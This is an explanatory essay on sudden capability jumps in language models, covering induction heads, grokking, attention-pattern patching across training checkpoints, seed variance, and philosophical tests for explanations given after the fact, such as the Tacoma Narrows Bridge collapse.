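*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, was an early attempt to tie a sudden change in training to particular attention heads. The team followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much each one's predictions improved with more preceding text, taking the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th. This difference stayed below 0.15 at first, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then hardly changed. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a passage as near the start.

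Induction heads formed in the same window. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. A head in an early layer has already copied information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Dursley" contains information about "Mrs". The induction head, in a later layer, matches the new "Mrs" to that information and predicts "Dursley". A one-layer model can't do this because the key at each position depends only on the token there, not on the one before.

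On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at predicting names that had already appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", which appears after "Mrs Dursley" has appeared twice, as one would expect from an induction head.

The timing alone could be a coincidence. Nearly all the models read the same text in the same order, and many other things could have changed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the design so that each key could include part of the previous token's key:

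new key = w × (key of this token) + (1 − w) × (key of the previous token)

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports an experiment in which each attention head could mix the current token's key with the previous token's, using a learned weight between 0 and 1. This gave one-layer models information about the preceding token that their keys otherwise lack. With this change, they developed the ability to use longer text to improve their predictions, which they had never otherwise acquired, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. The researchers also removed induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what followed, from small trained models. In models built only from attention heads, almost all the gain from longer text disappeared. They did not run removal experiments on their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so the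 evidence there is mostly correlational.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from function-vector heads, which represent the task shared by a set of worked examples. Barez and colleagues report that some induction heads turn into function-vector heads as training continues, and that function-vector heads become the main mechanism for learning from examples. An ability may therefore first appear through one mechanism and rely on another in the finished model. Their review also describes controlled experiments in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour and their combined effect produced the sharp change.

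### Progress behind a flat score

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a much smaller problem and came much closer to a complete explanation. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. Training repeatedly used the same 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all of those correctly but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 percent. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

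The researchers worked out the method the network had learned. It places the numbers around a circle, like a clock with 113 hours, so adding two numbers means adding two angles. Passing the top of the clock takes care of the remainder. To judge a possible answer c to the sum a + b, the network combines waves of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every wave equals 1 when c is correct, so with equal weights they add up to 5. For an answer that is one too high, they add up to about −2. Removing these five waves from the network's output reduced it to guessing, while removing everything else made its loss 70 percent lower.

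Knowing the method, Nanda and colleagues could measure its progress at earlier points in training. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five waves remain in the output, and the excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those waves are removed. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised answers without using the waves. From 1,400 to 9,400 passes the excluded loss rose, so the network was relying more on the waves, even for pairs it had memorised. Its loss on unseen pairs stayed high through both phases and dropped only when the memorised answers faded, between 9,400 and 14,000 passes.

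The memorised answers faded because of weight decay, a training rule that slightly shrinks every parameter at each step. The circle method needs smaller parameters than a table of memorised answers, so weight decay pushes the network towards it. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never grokked. With enough training data, there was no delay between memorising the training examples and generalising to new ones.

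Barez and colleagues cite a later account that explains grokking as competition between memorising and generalising. It also predicted new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that generalises goes back to memorising when it trains on less data. Experiments then confirmed ungrokking, which is a strong point in favour of the explanation.

But the researchers had to take the five values of k from the finished network before they could compute either measure. They write that they have no general way to predict when the transition will happen. It's also unclear how much of this applies to language models, which train on far more data and usually go through it far fewer times. Barez and colleagues say that nobody has shown that the quantitative results carry over to large-scale pretraining.

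### Moving attention patterns back in time

Baherwani and colleagues looked for sudden changes in models that had trained on ordinary text. They used the ten-seed runs from van der Wal and colleagues, whose models have up to 410 million parameters and belong to an openly available family called Pythia. Each run has 154 saved checkpoints. The team tested four simple abilities, with one prompt for each:

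- repeating the end of a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt
- completing a word, such as "attention", that had appeared before
- continuing a numbered list
- choosing the right name in a sentence about Mary and John.

Runs of the same size acquired the same ability at very different points in training, and some small models never acquired it. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to repeat the sequence, and larger models learned earlier on average. When a model acquired an ability, the probability of the right token rose abruptly between neighbouring checkpoints, so a scoring rule that gives no credit for near misses can't explain the jump. But neighbouring checkpoints are usually 1,000 training steps apart, and nobody knows how gradual the change was within that interval.

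Van der Wal and colleagues concluded from the same runs that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. They looked at benchmark results and broad properties of the models, while Baherwani's team looked at single prompts. Both findings can be true because models from different runs can have similar average scores even if they learn individual items at different times.

Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that could do a task with the one just before it. They ran the prompt through the later model and recorded each head's attention pattern. Then they ran the same prompt through the earlier model, replacing one head's pattern at a time with the later version, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. When they replaced the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once, the earlier model gained most of the ability.

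This is stronger evidence than finding that attention patterns and abilities change together. Training adjusts parameters throughout the model between two checkpoints, and many of those adjustments would coincide with a new ability without contributing to it. The experiment keeps every parameter of the earlier model fixed and changes only where 16 heads attend. If the ability then appears, the rest of the model must already have been able to use the information, and the earlier model failed because those heads weren't attending to the right places.

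On the repetition task, two of the heads spread their attention almost evenly at the earlier checkpoint. At the later checkpoint, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token the model should copy, much like the pair of heads involved in induction. In the sentence about Mary and John, one head shifted most of its attention from "John" to "Mary", the correct answer.

The experiment has two weaknesses. In a copying task, an attention pattern that points to the right token already provides much of the answer, so replacing patterns may help more here than in a task that needs several steps of reasoning. Sixteen heads are also a third of the 48 in the 70-million-parameter model, but only about 4% of the 384 in the largest model.

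The team also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt it used to measure the result. A stricter test would use one prompt to choose the heads and another to measure their effect. As a partial check, the researchers compared the top 16 heads for two copying prompts in seven runs of the largest model. The two sets shared six heads on average, compared with the one or two expected by chance, but in one run they shared only two. The same heads seem to matter across prompts, though not always.

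### Why some patterns are hard to find

The patching experiment doesn't explain why a pattern takes so long to learn or why it then appears suddenly. Nobody knows the right attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues invented tasks where they did know it.

In the first task, the model is given 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each new bit depends on three of the original ones. It is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise. For every new bit, the model has to learn which three matter out of 560 possible sets. A head that has found only two of the three does no better than guessing, because the third decides whether the count is odd or even. Training therefore provides little signal about which bits are right until the head has found all three.

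The loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell in steps. Each drop came when the model found the right bits for one position, and runs with different seeds found them in different orders. When the team added a bias that directed the heads towards the correct bits, the model learned smoothly and almost immediately. In a harder version, where each new bit depends on eight of the 16, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps without the bias but finished within 1,000 with it.

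A second task had a simple pattern, in which each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The researchers made it harder only by lengthening the rows. The initial flat stretch grew with row length, and with rows of 512 cells the model learned nothing in 10,000 steps. With a similar bias, the flat stretch lasted about 100 steps at every length. In these artificial tasks, sequence length and the number of relevant positions act as control variables that the researchers set directly. These variables affect the delay through the search for an attention pattern.

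More heads made both tasks easier, at least as long as each head remained large enough. More layers made the first task harder if anything, so the total number of parameters is not the quantity that matters here. The team suggests that each head searches for the pattern separately, which would help to explain why larger models succeed sooner. Suppose each head has a 2 percent chance of finding a pattern within a given time. With H heads, the chance that at least one finds it is

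1 − 0.98^H

That is 62 percent for the 48 heads of the 70-million-parameter model and more than 99.9 percent for the 384 heads of the largest model. These numbers are only an illustration, because real heads are not independent and the Pythia tasks needed several heads to change together.

The group also tried to make abilities appear earlier in new models with 160 million parameters. Training first on artificial sequences worked for word completion but didn't consistently help with numbered lists. The result is tentative because the experiment used only four seeds.

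### Hundreds of runs of the same model

Ten seeds can show that runs differ but are too few to show the shape of the distribution. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on addition with 200 seeds at each size, and on counting with 250. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, with markers to help align the digits, and tested on numbers of 40 digits. The counting models were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of up to 60.

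At many model sizes the results were bimodal, with some runs handling the longer problems well and others failing. On the counting task, accuracy jumped suddenly with model size for one seed and rose in an almost straight line for another, though the data and settings were the same. Pieces of the same steel plate also differ in toughness, but the Master Curve describes a single broad spread around a median rather than two groups.

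Exact-match scoring could have created the two groups, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, averaged over all answers. The addition runs still formed two clusters, most visibly at sizes where successes and failures were both common.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two model sizes. The first is the minimum capacity, the smallest size at which any run can succeed. For addition, successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers or, in a separate series that varied the width, at two heads per layer. Counting models with one layer never reached 60 numbers, however wide they were, although they were nearly perfect on the lengths they had practised. The second, larger size is the one at which success becomes the most common result. Between the two sizes, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A researcher who trains one model at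 each size will probably see a jump near the second size, and may wrongly conclude that smaller models could not have learned the task.

Larger models can also look worse because fewer runs succeed. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the models became wider. The dip occurred because fewer runs succeeded, while accuracy among the successful runs rose throughout.

Baherwani and colleagues argue that larger models succeed more often because they learn the necessary attention patterns sooner. This explanation fits the Pythia runs, which all stop at the same training step, but it fits Zhao's arithmetic models less well, because those trained until they had stopped improving on the problem lengths used in training. The models that failed had apparently learned a method that works for shorter problems, and more of the same training might not have changed it.

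In an experiment on English grammar, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, and the other moves the main one. Only the second works for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" With three layers, most of the 80 runs got around 70 percent of such sentences right. With six layers, most got all of them right and some got none. The runs that got none had learned to apply the wrong rule consistently. Tests that resembled the training examples could not have distinguished them from the runs that got everything right.

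### From simple tasks to exam questions

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from existing models, the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of the openly available Qwen2.5. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, an exam benchmark. They did 80 runs per mixture with the smaller model and, according to the paper's appendix, 20 with the larger one.

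With 5 percent exam questions in the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero. With 10 percent, they split into a group near zero and a group at 25 percent or above. With more than 20 percent, all the runs scored around 25 percent or better, a level the larger model's runs all reached with only 10 percent. The smaller model's split at 10 percent also appeared in the loss on the exam questions, where a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster. The runs' loss on their training text formed one smooth cluster, so someone watching only that loss would not have known which runs had learned to answer the exam.

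Guessing would score 25 percent, and a score near zero means the model is failing to produce valid answers. Most of this jump therefore comes from learning to reply with one of the offered letters, and it is little evidence of knowledge of history or law. The runs also started with nearly all the same parameters, because the team had randomised only the top of the network, so the experiment measures how reliably a model relearns something after damage. Full training runs from different seeds might vary more or less than these did.

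### One run at each size

A small calculation shows how easily chance can produce a convincing threshold. Suppose the probability that a run succeeds is 10 percent at the smallest of four model sizes, then 30, 60 and 90 percent. A laboratory trains one model at each size, and every model clearly succeeds or clearly fails. The probability that only the two largest succeed is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.34

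The other outcomes follow in the same way.

| What the laboratory sees | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the largest model succeeds | 23% |
| The two largest succeed | 34% |
| The three largest succeed | 15% |
| No single clean jump | 29% |

The first three rows add up to about 71 percent. In each, the graph shows failure up to some size and success from there on, although the underlying chance of success rises gradually. If two laboratories both see a clean jump, they will place it at different sizes about 63 percent of the time. Each could then come up with an explanation for why its threshold lies where it does.

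In ten runs at each of the four sizes, about one, three, six and nine would succeed, which is a gradual rise with no visible threshold. Even the smallest size in this example has enough capacity for the ability, though a single run there will usually fail.

### Is there an explanation for a frontier model?

All these experiments used small models or simple tasks. The largest model in the Pythia experiments has less than 1/400 as many parameters as GPT-3, a 2020 model. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings apply to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

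Nobody appears to have published a comparable causal account of how an ability arose in a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces mechanisms inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, but only after training. Knowing how the finished model does something doesn't tell us when or why it became able to. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's interpretability research, lists no paper up to July 2026 with a title or summary about explaining a jump between model generations. The studies of abrupt change in Barez and colleagues' 2026 review don't examine frontier models either. To repeat the Pythia experiment, researchers would need checkpoints from throughout a frontier model's training and ideally several runs with different seeds.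 Outsiders rarely have such checkpoints, and the extra runs would be extremely expensive.

In the closest study, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared nine reasoning models (0.5 to 32 billion parameters) with the base models they came from. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. The team identified 5 to 15 types of reasoning step in each one, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. For each type, they found a steering vector, a list of numbers that, when added to the base model's internal activity, makes it take that kind of step. They then had the base model write the solution while the reasoning model determined which vector to apply and when.

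This combination recovered about 76 percent of the improvement on mathematics problems for the four models that developers had trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. If the base model scored 40 and the reasoning model 80, the combination would score about 70. The researchers had to steer only around 5 to 12 percent of the tokens. They conclude that the base model could already carry out the steps and that reinforcement learning mainly taught it when to use them. For four models that had instead learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions, the combination recovered only 11 percent of the improvement. Two models with similar scores may therefore have improved for different reasons.

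The 76 percent probably overstates the base model's ability, because the reasoning model runs alongside it and chooses the kind of step wherever the two predict different next tokens. Some of the recovered ability may come from those choices. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) derived steering vectors from a base model's internal activity for backtracking, the step in which a model abandons one approach and tries another. The vectors reliably produced backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model. Venhoff's team had adjusted its vectors until they worked in the base model, which may account for the difference. Still, a base model can contain a representation connected with a skill without being able to use it. Both studies compare a model before and after extra training, so neither shows whether the ability appeared suddenly or gradually.

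## When does an explanation given afterwards show real understanding?

Anyone can think of an explanation for a jump once it has happened. George de Bothezat blamed the failure of fast propeller blades on a limit to the shear stress that air can bear. His explanation fitted the measurements but was wrong. Since the 1940s, philosophers have argued about what a good explanation must do besides fit the facts, especially whether it must show that the event was predictable.

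### Could the explanation have been a prediction?

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) gave a strict answer in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. They treat an explanation as an argument whose premises are general laws and the conditions that held beforehand, and whose conclusion describes the event. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then climbs. The glass heats first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass did. Given the laws of heat conduction and expansion, both the drop and the climb follow from putting the thermometer in hot water.

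The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must be testable and true. They must also include laws that the argument would be invalid without. Someone who knew all the premises before the thermometer touched the water could have used the same argument to predict the result. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore hold that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in when people give them. An explanation is incomplete if its premises could not have supported a prediction.

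Many everyday explanations are incomplete in this sense. People may say that a car turned over because a tyre burst at high speed, but they could not have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. Explaining a sudden capability jump by saying that "the model got big enough" is incomplete in the same way.

Hempel and Oppenheim also warn that an explanation can feel satisfying without predictive power. After heavy bombing, the people of a town may lose heart or become defiant, and either reaction seems natural once we know which one occurred. Biologists who attributed life to a "vital force" had a similar problem, because they had no laws for it. Gravitational fields are also invisible, but physicists have laws for how objects move in them.

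The word "emergence" can mislead in the same way. Hempel and Oppenheim argue that whether someone can predict a property depends on which other properties and which theories they have to work with. They were replying to some philosophers who had called the liquidity of water emergent because nobody could have predicted it from the properties of hydrogen and oxygen. For example, a solution of sarco-lactic acid rotates polarised light. A chemist can't predict this from the acid's elements alone, but can if they also know how the atoms are arranged and the law connecting such arrangements to rotation. It is also possible to predict a phenomenon before it first occurs. In 1871 Mendeleev described an unknown element, germanium, which chemists discovered in 1886.

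The 2022 definition of an emergent ability is relative in the same way, because it refers only to extrapolation from smaller models.

### Explaining what nobody could have predicted

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory* (1959) that we can understand an event without having been able to predict it. His example is paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis. Most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis, so a doctor should predict that a patient who has only syphilis so far won't develop it. If the patient does develop it, the doctor can still explain it by pointing to the syphilis.

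Hempel later replied that syphilis doesn't fully explain the paresis, just as buying a lottery ticket doesn't explain why someone won, even though only people who buy tickets can win. Both philosophers have a point, because they are answering different questions. Syphilis explains why this patient has paresis and a healthy neighbour doesn't, but not why this patient has it and another patient with syphilis doesn't.

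In the counting experiments by Zhao, Qin and colleagues, no one-layer model handled the longest sequences. An extra layer may therefore explain why a successful run did better than all the one-layer models, but it can't explain why that run succeeded when another that differed only in its seed failed.

Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 analysis covered only laws without exceptions, not statistical ones. When chance plays a part, it makes more sense to ask whether an explanation gives the right odds. The Master Curve gives the odds that steel will fracture, and engineers can check them by breaking many specimens. To check a similar claim about a language model, researchers would have to train the model many times.

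Some sciences have to explain events that happened only once. Cleland argues in *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science* that scientists often accept hypotheses about particular past events without any successful predictions, because the predictions are usually too vague to settle much. Geologists believe that an asteroid struck the Earth 66 million years ago because they found the crater and the layer of iridium it left, not because anyone could have predicted it. A jump between two released models is also a single past event. It may have left traces in the checkpoints from training, but outsiders can rarely examine those.

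People can also predict events that they can't explain. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but holding the needle in place won't prevent the storm. Johnson's 1953 formula likewise predicted the drag rise of new aircraft without any account of the shock.

### Fitting old data and predicting new data

A theory might fit the facts only because its author adjusted it to fit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a long debate about this. In the early literature, a theory "accommodated" a result if scientists already had the result when they built the theory, and "predicted" it if they confirmed the result only afterwards. Predictivists believe that a result supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it.

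It isn't obvious why it should matter whether the theory or the result came first, since both are the same either way. Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that the order matters because of overfitting, which means fitting the chance details of the data as well as the pattern behind them.

Suppose a quantity increases by 1 at each step, and someone measures it with small errors at steps 1 to 5, getting 1.2, 1.9, 3.3, 3.8 and 5.1. The best straight line misses some of these measurements by more than 0.2, but it predicts 5.97 for step 6, where the true value is 6. A curve with terms up to the fourth power can pass through all five points exactly, but it predicts 12.2 for step 6.

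Thresholds are easy to overfit too. Suppose five language models have taken a test and two have passed. A researcher looks for some quantity, such as the number of layers or the share of computer code in the training data, on which both successful models rank above the three that failed. A quantity that has nothing to do with the test will rank them this way one time in ten. If the researcher tries 20 unrelated quantities that vary independently, the chance that at least one works is

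1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88

If a researcher chooses a quantity because it separates the models that pass a test from those that fail, it will appear to have a clean threshold even if it is unrelated to passing. New models are a good check because the researcher can't have chosen the quantity to suit them. If five more models take the test and two pass, an unrelated quantity's threshold has at most a 1 in 10 chance of separating them correctly.

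Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a poor method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. This seems right, and it means an explanation given afterwards can still be strong if its author had little freedom to adjust it to fit the data. Langley's engineers explained the drag rise years after the first measurements, but they used an existing theory of shock waves.

Accommodation, or building a theory to fit existing data, may even have an advantage over prediction. Dellsén argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that the data are less likely to have been fabricated or manipulated, because nobody could have altered them to suit a theory that didn't exist yet.

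### How knowing the outcome changes people's judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

In the first experiment, students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, each with four possible outcomes. One event was a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students were not told how the war ended. The others read an extra sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as the true one, so most received false information. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the description. These are the average estimates from one group of 100 students.

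| Outcome | Students told nothing | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The last column adds up to 170 percent, although all the students had read the same description of the war. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across events and groups of students. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

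Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. In another group, students rated each fact's relevance on a seven-point scale. Students who believed the British had won gave 5.8 to the fact that British officers had learned caution only after "sharp reverses", while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1.

Fischhoff acknowledges that it can be reasonable to learn from an outcome. So in the second experiment, he asked students who knew what had happened to answer as they would have without knowing. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who didn't know. In the third experiment, students had to guess the answers of others who had not known the outcome, and the difference was 8.7 points.

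FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this work and two failures. The successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), followed the second experiment very closely with 890 participants. The same researchers also repeated a 1977 study of how people judge scientific results and found hindsight bias there too. The two failed attempts, from 2024 and 2025, also looked at depressive symptoms. By 2012 hindsight bias had featured in more than 800 papers on subjects from medical diagnosis to labour disputes, so it probably exists, but the size of the effect in the original experiments is less certain.

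The bias could affect any claim that someone should have seen a jump coming. Becker thought Langley could have found the cause of the drag rise sooner, but he wrote this decades later, when he knew which of the laboratory's readings had mattered. The notch tests of the 1890s look like a clear warning about welded ships, partly because we know the ships broke.

Records from before the event are better evidence of understanding. For example, Stack's warning to aeronautical engineers was published years before Virden's fatal dive in a P-38. Readers can likewise check Wei and colleagues' 2022 list of candidates for emergence against what models later learned.

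### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

A wrong explanation can last for decades if it is familiar and easy to teach. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington state, opened in July 1940. On 7 November, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, its deck began twisting back and forth, and about an hour later the middle of the bridge fell into the water. Physics teachers have shown students film of the collapse ever since.

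Many textbooks explained the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge by resonance. Small pushes on a swing build up into a large motion if they match the swing's natural rhythm. Wind can also push a bridge rhythmically, because swirls of air break away alternately from the top and bottom of the deck. Physics Today's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* quotes an account in which the wind's force was "in resonance with a natural frequency of the structure".

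In 1991 the engineers Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan showed that this was wrong. In a wind of that speed, swirls of air would have broken away from the deck about once a second, but the deck was twisting only about once every five seconds. For resonance to build up the twisting, the two rates would have had to be close. In a passage quoted on *Mark Ketchum's Bridge Aerodynamics Page*, they attribute the failure to "self-excitation" and call it fundamentally different from forced resonance.

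In self-excited flutter, the push doesn't need a rhythm of its own. When the deck twists, it changes the flow of air around it, and the changed flow pushes the deck further in the direction in which it is already moving. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a simple version of the mathematics. With y for the deck's displacement, t for time and dots for rates of change, it is

ÿ + (b − a)ẏ + Ω²y = 0

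Here b is the damping, which takes energy out of the motion, and Ω sets the natural frequency. The term a represents the air feeding energy in, and it depends on the wind speed. The peaks of the motion change in proportion to

e^((a − b)t/2)

Any twist dies away if a is smaller than b, and its peaks grow if a is larger. If a exceeds b by 0.02 per second, the peaks double about every 69 seconds, and if b exceeds a by the same amount, they halve in that time. A slight increase in wind speed can therefore turn a harmless wobble into one that grows until other effects limit the motion or the bridge breaks. Wind speed is the control variable for this regime change, and the threshold is the speed at which a equals b.

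Resonance and flutter also differ in how they affect a bridge in stronger winds. A resonant bridge should move most near one wind speed and less above it, while a fluttering bridge does not steady as the wind rises past the threshold. According to Physics Today, Bernard Feldman found in 2003 that the size of the twisting motion showed no resonance as the wind speed varied.

This explanation had experimental support by 1941, when a report to the US Federal Works Agency included wind-tunnel tests showing how the air affected the damping of a twisting model of the deck. Green and Unruh (2006), in *The failure of the Tacoma Bridge*, write that there had always been plenty of evidence that the air fed the motion. They were still trying to explain physically how it did so, since "self-excitation" only names the kind of process.

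Even accounts based on flutter can be wrong. The American Physical Society says the forces on the twisting bridge were "no longer caused by wind". The deck's motion controlled the timing of those forces, but all the energy came from the wind.

The replacement bridge opened in 1950 with open trusses and gaps in the roadway that let air through. It has survived, but it is also much stiffer than the old one, and someone who blamed resonance for the collapse would have recommended extra stiffness too. An intervention is most informative when the competing explanations predict different effects.

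### Four tests

These arguments and mistakes suggest four things to ask of an explanation given after a jump:

- Has anyone observed the mechanism by some means other than the jump itself? Nobody ever did this for de Bothezat's limit on shear stress.
- Does changing the mechanism move or remove the jump? Holding a barometer's needle still fails this test.
- Does a control variable locate the threshold, or at least give the odds of a jump? The wind speed at which swirls match the deck's natural frequency was the wrong place to look for Tacoma's threshold.
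- Does the account correctly predict cases that nobody used in building it? An overfitted threshold usually won't.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning by Zhilin Zhao of Sun Yat-sen University, has a similar list. Zhao asks anyone who claims that a new mechanism produced an ability to find a feature or circuit that predicts the ability. Removing the mechanism should remove the ability, putting it back should restore the ability, and a mathematical model should predict the threshold. This list is more specific about interventions but doesn't separately require success on new cases.

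Here are the four tests applied to two physical jumps and two in language models.

| Jump | Mechanism observed independently? | Intervention moves or removes it? | Control variable locates the threshold? | Account predicts new cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transonic drag | Yes: photographs show the shock | Yes: thin or swept wings delay the rise | Yes, approximately: engineers can calculate the critical Mach number | Yes: Whitcomb's analysis showed that the first F-102 would be too slow |
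| Brittle fracture | Yes: notched bars snap in laboratory tests | Yes: better ship designs had far fewer serious fractures | Partly: temperature, but each steel needs its own tests | Partly: the Master Curve covers many steels, but the 15 foot-pound rule failed on newer ones |
| Exact-match arithmetic | Partly: larger models made fewer token errors, but the test had only four models | Yes: partial credit removes the jump | Partly: loss per token and answer length, if errors are independent | Partly: similar scoring produced jumps in image models, but new scores are hard to forecast |
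| Copying in small models | Yes: attention moves to the token that the model should copy | Yes: later attention patterns give an earlier checkpoint most of the ability | No: the training step varies with the seed | Partly: a redesigned one-layer model gained from longer text, but nobody can predict when a run will jump |

Some of these answers are debatable. The intervention in the arithmetic experiment changed only the scoring, not the model, but it still counts because the explanation is about the scoring. Sequence length acts as a control variable in Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks, but no one has found an equivalent for models trained on ordinary text.

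The explanation of copying is better than its "No" might suggest. Scriven would accept it, since researchers know a good deal about what changes in the model even though they can't predict when. Hempel and Oppenheim would probably call it incomplete, and they would be right that it doesn't explain why a model learns to copy sooner with one seed than with another.

The answers also depend on when someone asks. The case of drag would have failed the first test in 1925, before anyone had photographed the shock on a wing, though the physics was the same. Research on jumps in language models is only a few years old, which may partly explain its weaker results.

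### Would the drag rise survive a change of metric?

Changing the metric can make a jump look gradual in physical systems as well as in language models. On Mason's curve, the added drag grows as the fourth power of the amount by which the aircraft's Mach number exceeds its critical Mach number. An engineer could instead report the fourth root of the added drag, which would rise in a straight line above that point.

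| Mach number above critical | Added drag coefficient | Fourth root of added drag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | 0.032 | 0.42 |

In the last column, doubling the excess speed only doubles the score, so the steep rise becomes a straight line. But the shock is still on the wing, and the aircraft needs just as much extra thrust as before.

On this idealised curve, the new score still stays flat below the critical Mach number and starts to climb there, because the fourth root of zero is zero. Rescaling can remove the steepness but not the difference between no added drag and some. Similarly, Du and colleagues found that MMLU scores stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2, and the flat stretch remained when they used a continuous score.

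A curve can also be smooth because it averages over two distinct processes, as it does in steel. When a steel test bar breaks in the middle of its transition range, part of the broken surface has cleaved and part has torn. Suppose a fully cleaved bar absorbs 5 joules and a fully torn one absorbs 100. If energy divides in proportion to area, which is only roughly true, a bar that is half cleaved and half torn absorbs about 52. The absorbed energy rises smoothly with temperature because the torn share grows, even though cleaving and tearing are different processes. An average score over many exam questions can similarly hide abrupt changes on individual questions.

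Engineers also choose the threshold for steel by convention. A gradual rise in toughness shows up as a sudden change from fail to pass because a ship either breaks or holds. Brittle fracture still isn't a product of the scoring, because the steel's crystals do cleave in the cold.

Nor do physicists require a perfectly sharp break before they call something a phase transition. In theory, exact discontinuities appear only in infinitely large systems. Zhao's monograph applies this idea to learning. An ability is a candidate for emergence if its curve is smooth in every finite model but approaches a sharp step as the models grow. Near the threshold, the score may follow a formula such as

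score ≈ F[(λ − λ₀) × s^(1/ν)]

Here λ is the condition that researchers vary, such as the diversity of the training tasks, λ₀ is its threshold, and s is the size of the system. F is a fixed smooth curve, and ν determines how fast the transition narrows as s grows. If ν is 2, a system 100 times larger has a transition one-tenth as wide. Looking for this narrowing across models of different sizes would tell researchers more than checking whether a single curve is smooth. Zhao adds that even a transition that becomes sharp in the limit of infinite size doesn't prove that a new mechanism has formed.

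The small network that learned to add on a clock face is the best counterexample from a model's internals. Its reliance on the circle method grew smoothly, even though the network was changing from one method to another.

A smooth curve under another metric is therefore not enough to show that nothing really changed. It does undermine the sudden jump in score as evidence for a new mechanism, because steady improvement could have produced the same graph. To show that there was no new mechanism, researchers need evidence that the same process continued throughout. The way GPT-3's accuracy on arithmetic fell as answers got longer is some evidence of this.

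Engineers have seen both the shock and the cleaved crystals, but nobody has found anything comparable for most reported jumps in language models. A sceptic can reasonably withhold belief in a new mechanism until someone does. Still, the lack of a finding is not strong evidence against one, because for most of these jumps nobody has looked closely enough inside the models.

For a disputed case such as MMLU, researchers could compare checkpoints from just before and just after the loss reached 2.2. If they found a component that formed in between, and removing it returned the score to chance while barely affecting the model's loss on ordinary text, that would be good evidence of a new mechanism, no matter how gradually the probability of the right answer rose. If the same components did the same work at both checkpoints, only a little more accurately at the later one, the sceptic would probably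 be right.

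## Have the large capability jumps of 2026 been explained?

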